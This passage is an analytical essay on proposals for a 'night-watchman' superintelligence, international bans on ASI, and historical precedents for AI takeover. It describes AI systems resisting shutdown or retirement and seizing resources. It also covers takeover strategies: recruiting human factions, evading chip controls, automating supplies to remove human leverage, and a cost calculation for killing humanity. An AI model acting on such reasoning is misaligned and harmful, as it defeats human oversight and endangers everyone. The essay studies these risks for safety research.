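The most detailed proposal is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post that was online by October 2025. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. An alignment researcher wrote the post after a week at Forethought, a research organisation, and only later heard that Dalrymple and Eric Drexler had come up with nearly the same idea in 2022. In the post's scenario, the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and are a year or two away from it. Researchers are assumed to have solved alignment, meaning that they can build an AI that reliably has the goals they intend. The two countries would then agree to build one AI to keep the peace, instead of two rival ones.

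The name comes from political theory, where Robert Nozick's night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does little else. The proposed AI would do this between countries and leave ordinary murders to the police.

| Duty | What the AI would do | Part of a bare veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Block rival superintelligences | Stop the training, or audit the new AI | Yes |
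| Protect its own mandate | Resist shutdown or changes outside the agreed procedure | Yes |
| Improve itself | Raise the level of AI that it can safely allow | No, though it loosens the veto |
| Stop invasions and mass killing | Warn the attacker, then destroy the weapons | No |
| Stop early claims to space | Turn back probes sent to colonise it | No |
| Prevent lock-in | Stop AI from making a dictatorship permanent | No |
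| Stop extortion | Forbid threats to offend or harm the other side in negotiations | No |

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, for example, the watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone. Stopping bioterrorists would require closer surveillance, which the author hopes can stay minimal.

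The author defends the rule on space by imagining a treaty in 1700 in which England gave each of the other great powers part of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by this treaty, because the governments of 1700 did not know what they were giving away and could not speak for later generations. The author thinks a country that bought a large part of space today would have no better claim to it.

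The duty to prevent permanent dictatorship fits poorly with the watchman's other duties. To perform it, the watchman would have to judge how a government treats its own citizens, which goes beyond controlling a country's external conduct and counts as dominion on Watson's spectrum.

The largest difference from Goertzel's design is that the watchman improves itself. Goertzel's Nanny stays roughly as it is, which makes its goals easier to preserve but holds back everyone else's technology for as long as it rules. The watchman can let others advance because it stays ahead of them, but its goals have to survive the repeated redesign that Goertzel wanted to avoid. It would also need a great deal of computing power, so the author suggests letting it earn money in the world economy by ethical means, and proposes no limit on how much it could own.

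The major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. The agreement should not name the United States or China, in case they no longer matter in a hundred years. The author hopes that the watchman will be a transition, perhaps to a world government that countries join freely. The consensus rule makes this transition less certain, because any major power that did well under the watchman could refuse to retire it.

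In a less trusting world, the arrangement could be looser. An American watchman and a Chinese one could oversee each other's countries, or several AIs could each guard against one danger. In another proposal, no country will give the watchman weapons, so it prevents wars by diplomacy. It would not be a singleton, because a determined great power could ignore it.

### Objections to the night watchman

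Some readers of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that any great power would give up war as a last resort. The author expects a compromise like the American Constitution, which the states accepted despite their quarrels over slavery and representation because they all wanted a union. The agreement might even exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The comparison is discouraging because the American compromise over slavery ended in a civil war. With the Taiwan exemption, the watchman would not stop one of the invasions most likely to start a war between two great powers.

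A subtler objection is that banning war changes every other negotiation. What a country can get in talks depends on what would happen if the talks failed, which at present could be war. Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute resources in space worth 100. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. If they make a deal instead and split equally the 20 they save by not fighting, A gets 70 and B gets 30. Now suppose the watchman bans war, and neither side may claim anything without the other's consent. Both get nothing if the talks fail, so an equal split gives each of them 50, and A loses 20 by accepting the watchman.

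A may still accept if it fears a catastrophe more. Otherwise the powers have to agree beforehand on what each will get if negotiations break down. The reader who raised this thought existing property rights would work on Earth but saw nothing similar for space. Settling it would force today's governments to decide some questions that the author wants to leave to wiser people later.

The scope of "keeping the peace" is also unclear. One reader asked what the watchman would do if China sent police to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a people facing genocide tried to secede. The post lists genocide among the things to prevent but does not mention secession. Another reader worried about AI propaganda, where it is hard to tell legitimate persuasion from an attack. The author proposes that the powers write down the cases they can foresee and leave the rest to something like a court. Alternatively,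 the watchman could simulate a panel of people and follow its verdict, or work out a fair bargain in proportion to each country's power. Under either alternative, the watchman would be interpreting the limits on itself. A human court would avoid that problem, but one reader pointed out that powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges.

The readers also disagreed about surveillance. One suggested AI inspectors whose memories people could wipe, so that the only information to leave a search would be a report on biological weapons. Another answered that nobody would believe the searches were only for weapons, and that later governments would be tempted to use them for other things.

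Several readers feared the monopoly itself. Unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, a ban on superintelligence limits what a country can invent as well as what it can destroy. The author replies that the permitted level will rise as the watchman improves. But the watchman would always stay above that level and would decide the size of the gap.

One reader questioned whether a neutral watchman is possible, citing emergent misalignment, the finding that training an AI on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. If narrow training has broad effects, an AI trained only to keep the peace would probably pick up other values too, and governments would not trust it to be neutral. Another reader asked why people who could align a superintelligence would settle for a watchman instead of building an AI to make everyone flourish. The post has a good answer to this, which is that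 rival powers are more likely to agree on preventing a war than on what a good future is, and that a mistake about the future could be permanent.

### If the AI has other goals

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its builders intended, could have its own reasons to act like a night watchman. It would block rivals because they could defeat it, and it might stop wars that threatened its factories or power supply. Replacing human governments could be more trouble than it was worth, at least for a time.

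| | Aligned watchman | Misaligned AI with the same veto |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs | Allows more as it improves | Blocks any that could replace it |
| Shutdown | Accepts it by the agreed procedure | Prevents it, or delays until nobody can force it |
| Resources | Earns what its duties require | Takes whatever its own goals require |
| Space | Keeps it unclaimed for later generations | Keeps others out and uses it |
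| Human government | Leaves it alone because that is its mandate | Leaves it alone while that is convenient |

People would have trouble telling an aligned watchman from a misaligned one early on. Even an aligned watchman must resist anyone who tries to shut it down without the agreed consensus, so resistance alone would not show that it was misaligned. A vote by all the major powers to retire it would be a better test, but if the AI refused to retire, nobody could do anything about it.

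AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, has two endings. In the first, misaligned American and Chinese AIs negotiate what looks like a peace between their countries and create a joint successor, Consensus-1. A robot economy spreads until it reaches the land that people still control, and Consensus-1 then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the second, the American AI is loyal to a small committee of company leaders and officials, and China's is misaligned but weaker. The Americans secure the Chinese AI's cooperation by granting it resources in distant space. The committee happens to use its power fairly well. Both endings are fictional and aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is, but the second illustrates how a loyal AI can still answer to very few people.

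A 2026 scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, also has an AI called Consensus-1, which this time enforces a treaty. One reader objected that the ending assumed humans would still be the administrators.

### Bans run by governments

People could also forbid superintelligence without building one to enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, assumes, contrary to the night-watchman post, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence or will learn soon. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop everyone, themselves included, from developing superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades.

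The draft limits the computation used to train an AI, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough to forbid the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also restricts research on AI algorithms, since better methods get more out of the same computation.

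Inspectors would concentrate on chips, which are easier to count than software because they are expensive and come from few suppliers. Rome could likewise count Carthage's warships more easily than its trained men. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of those are useful, a hidden group of 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about two weeks to reach 10²². The chip limit would therefore help enforce the higher threshold much more than the lower one.

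Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary, and suppress their AI projects if they refused. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, so smaller countries would be subject to someone else's veto here too, though people could repeal this one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the plan does not exist yet and that it opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

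The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported on a milder plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, and his colleague Thomas Larsen. They want all the major powers to agree to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, because they expect it to take about one year otherwise. The AI researcher David Krueger founded the organisation Evitable to end the race altogether. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he too would leave enforcement mainly to governments.

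## Does the historical comparison hold for a veto-only AI?

One reason to doubt that an AI could take control of the world is that the world is too complicated to run. Roughly 200 governments make decisions for more than eight billion people, and no central office could replace them all. A veto-only AI would not have to replace them, just as the Qing never had to govern Korea. The historical cases suggest an argument along these lines:

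1. Suzerains dominated large populations with very few administrators.
2. They could do this because they had superior force, could detect what they had forbidden, and dealt with local rulers who preferred obeying to fighting.
3. A dominant AI could have the same advantages.
4. The difficulty of governing the world therefore does not, by itself, stop an AI from dominating it.

This argument is an inference from the cases, and the proposals for a Nanny or a night watchman do not rely on it. If it works, it removes one objection to the idea of a dominant AI, but it leaves open whether anyone could build one and whether people would be safe under it.

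The claim that suzerains needed few administrators is mostly right. The East India Company controlled its Indian allies with 615 political officers over about ninety years, but by the 1850s it also had more than 200,000 soldiers. Suzerains needed fewer tax collectors and judges, but they still needed an army, or at least a reputation for having one.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

The main historical comparison in writing about AI takeover concerns conquest rather than suzerainty. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs, Francisco Pizarro the Incas, and Afonso de Albuquerque several powers around the Indian Ocean. Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he ambushed and captured the Inca emperor. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concluded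 that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world if its technology and diplomacy are better, even if not by much, so an AI might not need a miraculous weapon to take over.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, Kokotajlo called military takeover a diplomatic process. A conqueror wins battles and also persuades people that he is the claimant everyone else will end up obeying. Each victory brings him allies for the next one. Kokotajlo estimated that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. An AI could similarly start as the adviser to one human faction and be its real ruler by the time the faction won.

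Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. After readers objected that epidemics accounted for much of the conquerors' success, he added that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew that suggestion after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign is the best reason for withdrawing it, because he had no help from plague or civil war. But he wanted only a chain of ports, so his success does not show that a few hundred men could have conquered a healthy Mexico.

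The conquistadors are also better evidence about gaining power than about using it sparingly. In Peru they first ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. He escaped, led a revolt and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco, the capital. By 1572 the Spanish had executed the last independent Inca ruler and were governing Peru through their own officials.

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* compared the plan to a more modern case, the United States trying to police the world while promising to leave other countries alone unless they threatened their neighbours or violated basic human rights. The reader suggested that an AI might make more credible promises and might not use its surveillance for other purposes.

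Historical comparisons can support opposite conclusions. Someone who expects a dominant AI to be harmless can cite the Ming, who gave up governing Vietnam in 1427 and mostly left it alone afterwards, while someone who expects harm can cite Cortés. People can also use history selectively. If AI is so unlike earlier powers that it will avoid whatever caused them to fall, their success is weak evidence that an AI would succeed. The comparison is most useful for identifying the conditions that domination depended on, which one can then check separately for AI.

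### Would an AI have enough force?

The Huns and the Aztecs lost soldiers whenever they lost vassals. An AI that relied on human soldiers, engineers and power companies would have a similar weakness. It could avoid this by acquiring its own factories and robots, but governments might notice it doing so.

Several of those governments have nuclear weapons. The bargaining model measures force by the chance of winning a war, but a nuclear state with almost no chance of winning could still destroy the data centres that an AI runs on. Until an AI could prevent or survive such an attack, it would not have the kind of superiority that Rome had over Carthage.

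Kokotajlo's account suggests that the required advantage may be smaller than it looks. He said he would have guessed from the conquistadors' equipment that they could beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they defeated empires about ten thousand times bigger. A reader of the talk suggested that conquest might work like an epidemic, where above some threshold each success makes the next one easier. How far the conqueror gets would then depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the original advantage. This is plausible for an AI that can recruit people as it goes. If so, an AI just below the threshold might get nowhere, and nobody knows where the threshold is.

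### Could it see what it had forbidden?

Advanced AI chips, which come from few suppliers, are the closest modern equivalent to warships and city walls. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity.

Albuquerque's campaign shows how control of a few chokepoints can fail. The Portuguese planned to hold the main ports of the Indian Ocean to decide who could trade across it. They made merchant ships carry Portuguese passes. At Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, they left the local king on his throne and took tribute from him. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. By the middle of the century, large amounts of pepper were again reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea.

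Better algorithms could similarly let AI developers get around controls on chips. Under the limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, a hidden group of 16 powerful chips would need about four years to complete a forbidden training run. If improved methods halved the necessary computation every year, then after ten years the same chips could complete an equivalent run in about a day and a half. The ban would then have to cover smaller groups of chips, research on algorithms, or both.

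Most of that equipment and knowledge has civilian uses. Hospitals and weather services run large computations, and a mathematician may improve a training method while working on another problem. Carthage's timber also had civilian uses, but timber was one material and a navy took years to build. A ban on rival AI could expand until it regulated much of industry and science. Local governments would then stay in office but lose control of an important part of domestic policy, which is closer to dominion than to hegemony on Watson's spectrum.

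An AI could inspect far more thoroughly than a few envoys, and might read most of the world's electronic messages. But even an accurate test produces many false alarms when offences are rare. Suppose ten of a million computing sites are breaking the ban. A test that catches 99 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about ten real offenders and 10,000 innocent sites. The AI could then inspect all of them much more closely or punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

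### Would governments prefer to obey?

A bare veto would take away only part of a state's external sovereignty, which the bargaining model treats as all or nothing. Governments could still trade, make alliances and send ambassadors, but could not build a rival AI. To extend the model to this case, let v be the share of external sovereignty that the veto removes. With no tribute to pay, a government that submits keeps all its resources, D, and the rest of its sovereignty, (1 − v)S. A government that stays independent keeps D + S but survives only with probability p. It should submit when

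p < 1 − vS/(D + S)

If D and S are both 100 and v is 0.3, a government does better to submit whenever its chance of surviving alone is below 85 per cent. If the AI also restricts war, negotiation and space travel, v might rise to 0.8, which would lower the threshold to 60 per cent. So governments should accept a narrow veto much more readily than a broad one. In a dangerous race to build superintelligence, some might ask for a narrow veto, as weak kings asked for treaties with Assyria.

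One reader of the night-watchman post liked the basic idea but thought for this reason that the extra rules on space and negotiation could make the whole agreement fail.

The calculation also assumes that the AI will keep its side of the bargain, because the model treats the suzerain's protection as certain. Carthage is a reason to doubt this, since Rome attacked it in 149 BC even after it had handed over hostages and weapons. If there is only a 90 per cent chance that the AI will keep its side, and the government loses everything otherwise, the 85 per cent threshold falls to about 77 per cent.

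A ruler who prefers to obey may also be unable to keep the state obedient. King Gwanghaegun of Korea lost his throne partly for trying to stay on good terms with the Manchus. An elected leader who accepted an AI's authority could lose office for doing so, and the successor might be less cautious.

### A suzerain that wants no tribute

A veto-only AI demands no tribute, so t is zero in the bargaining model. Suzerainty is then worth b, the security value of controlling the other state's foreign policy, and direct rule is worth b − d, where d is the cost of administration. Because direct rule adds this cost and no benefit, an AI that cares only about preventing rivals should leave the existing governments in place, however cheap officials are.

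Imperfect enforcement can change this result, as it could for a suzerain that took tribute. Suppose that a ban holds with probability q and costs e to enforce. The veto alone is then worth q₁b − e₁, while direct rule is worth q₂b − e₂ − d. Direct rule is better when

d < (q₂ − q₁)b + (e₁ − e₂)

or in words, when governing costs less than the extra security and the savings on enforcement that it brings.

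An AI could also take over only the computing industry, much as Oyo put toll gates in one province and took tribute elsewhere. The table compares the three arrangements using invented figures. The ban holds with a probability of 99 per cent under the veto alone, 99.8 per cent if the AI controls computing and 99.9 per cent if it governs everything. Total enforcement and administration costs are 10, 11 and 34 respectively.

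| Value of security, b | Veto alone | Veto and control of computing | Direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **89** | 88.8 | 65.9 |
| 1,000 | 980 | **987** | 965 |
| 10,000 | 9,890 | **9,969** | 9,956 |
| 100,000 | 98,990 | 99,789 | **99,866** |

In the last row of the table, direct rule wins because it is 0.1 percentage points more reliable than control of computing. For most historical suzerains, b was limited. The Ming, for example, lost Vietnam but remained the strongest state in East Asia. One successful rival could stop an AI from doing anything it wanted for the rest of its possible existence, so b could be enormous compared with any administrative saving. Machine officials could also make d very small, so an AI that left governments alone because governing them was expensive would have less reason to do so each year.

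Direct rule does not always make a ban more reliable, though. When the British annexed Awadh in 1856, they helped provoke a revolt they had not faced under indirect control. If people resist an AI more strongly when it governs them, q₂ could be lower than q₁. Higher stakes would then strengthen the case for leaving governments in place.

The assumption that the AI takes no tribute may also fail. Even the Nanny and the night watchman would need resources, and a misaligned AI might want all the electricity and land it could get. Once an AI takes resources, leakage matters again, and transport and communication are much better now than when Mysore replaced its tax farmers with officials.

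### Which causes of collapse would remain?

Dominant powers often fell apart when a ruler died. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argued that succession is the key to how long totalitarian regimes last. As long as such a regime has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or it falls behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief in the regime. He therefore thought the greatest dangers were any technology that solved the succession problem and any movement towards world government. A dominant AI could solve the succession problem and also move the world towards a single government. Caplan was writing about totalitarian states, which control far more of life than a suzerain does, but needing no heir and having no foreign rivals would help either kind of ruler to last.

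An AI does not grow old, and it can store its goals in several places and correct damaged copies. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. This redundancy protects the record of a goal, but not its interpretation. Two copies of the AI with the same goals can disagree because they have seen different evidence. Identical goals can even make them rivals. If each copy's goal is to keep itself in power, "itself" refers to a different machine in each.

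Self-improvement also creates successors. Each time the night watchman builds a better version of itself, the new version must have the same goals, whereas a king had to worry about his succession only once. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is only about 37 per cent.

Leakage would be more dangerous to a veto-only AI than it was to a tribute collector. Oyo lost only some coral when Dahomey withheld it, but the AI might lose its whole position if one state secretly built a rival superintelligence. If 195 governments each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all of them would comply for ten years would be about 14 per cent. Not every violation would succeed, and the AI would often have time to stop one, but it could not ignore small violations as a khan could ignore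 a few missing roubles.

The khans lost control partly because one family of deputies collected tribute for generations and used it to grow strong. A veto-only AI would give its deputies no tribute to skim, but they could still divert confiscated chips or use inspections against their competitors. The night-watchman post suggests splitting the watchman into separate systems for deciding what to do, checking that the decision is within the watchman's powers, and carrying it out. This could preserve the kind of rivalry through which the khans learned about missing silver, but it would work less well if all three systems came from the same training process and had the same flaw.

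The historical hegemonies most often ended in defeat by another great power. An AI that dominated the whole world would face no outside power, and its subjects would have no outside ally. This is probably its greatest advantage over Rome or the Qing. It would not have that advantage while it was still competing with other AIs. A settlement in space might also eventually become an outside power, so the AI would have a reason to control launches.

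A coordinated revolt would also be harder. People join a revolt when they expect others to join, and an AI that could read their messages could arrest the organisers or spread doubt among them. If the AI's forces were machines, a country that changed sides would take no soldiers with it. But as long as people ran the AI's power stations and chip factories, they could refuse to work. The Aztec army had a similar weakness on long marches, when it depended on food from tributary towns. An AI could remove this weakness by automating its supplies, which would deprive people of their strongest means of pressure.

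Distance limited earlier empires as well. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk noted that large premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation. The limit cannot have been fixed, since the Qing ruled roughly 300 million people by 1800. Messages between Sarai and Moscow took weeks, whereas an AI could contact any government on Earth in less than a second.

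A veto-only AI could still lose control through internal failure, as the Yuan and Oyo lost vassals when their own governments broke down. It could also fail in ways that no kingdom could. For example, a software error might disable every copy at once, whereas a suzerain's garrisons would not all fail together. The AI could restore itself from a backup, but a rival might need only a brief outage to act.

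### Why would it spare anyone?

A veto-only AI could therefore be much harder to remove than any historical suzerain, but durability is little evidence that people would be safe. Spanish rule in Mexico lasted three hundred years, yet most of central Mexico's native population died in the first century, mainly from disease. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish also broke their treaties with their native allies. A reader of his talk added that Tlaxcala, their most important ally, continued to receive better treatment than other peoples. But Tlaxcala had nobody outside Mexico to help it if the Spanish changed their minds.

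Historical suzerains usually had practical reasons to keep their vassals alive. The Huns and the Uighurs wanted gold and silk, which living taxpayers had to supply. The Ming wanted Korea as a buffer against Japan. The Spanish needed workers and used the tribute and labour systems they found in Mexico. Even where a suzerain had no use for a people, killing or expelling them would have required a dangerous campaign.

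An AI might have none of these reasons. A bare veto is attractive because an AI that takes nothing from the people it dominates has no reason to govern them. But it also loses no income if they disappear. The hegemon in Kirk's model stops short of ruining its client because it wants to extract more later, and an AI that extracts nothing would lack that reason for restraint. A global AI also needs no buffer states. If it could build robots and biological weapons, it might find conquest very easy.

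The comparison in the table assumes that the human population survives, so it leaves out the possibility that an AI kills everyone to eliminate all potential rivals. Suppose it could do this at a one-off cost of 60. This would be worth 9,940 to the AI if b is 10,000, which is less than control of computing, but 99,940 if b is 100,000, which is more than any option in the table. Rome made a similar choice when it destroyed Carthage after half a century of peace, when the city was no longer paying Rome anything and might one day have become dangerous again.

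The figures apply only to an AI that puts no value on human life. An aligned veto-only AI would count the deaths as an enormous loss that no gain in security could make up for. Its restraint would come from its goals, so the restraint would not disappear when people stopped being useful. A misaligned AI might hold back for a while because it was unsure of winning or still needed human workers. It might also value people slightly and let them keep the Earth because it would lose little by doing so, but that can't be relied on.

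An AI that never harmed people could also leave them at risk from their own governments. Munro thought that protection from rebellion and invasion made Indian princes govern worse. A watchman that ended war would remove the danger of invasion, and governments with robot police and automated industries would have less to fear from rebellion. They would also depend less on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. A reader of the night-watchman post raised a related worry, that economic growth would no longer depend on people doing well.

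Another reader of the post preferred several watchmen with separate territories and free movement between them, so that people could leave a bad watchman's territory. This would restore one of the checks that a single watchman removes. It would also bring back rival great powers, and people could leave only as long as each watchman kept its borders open.
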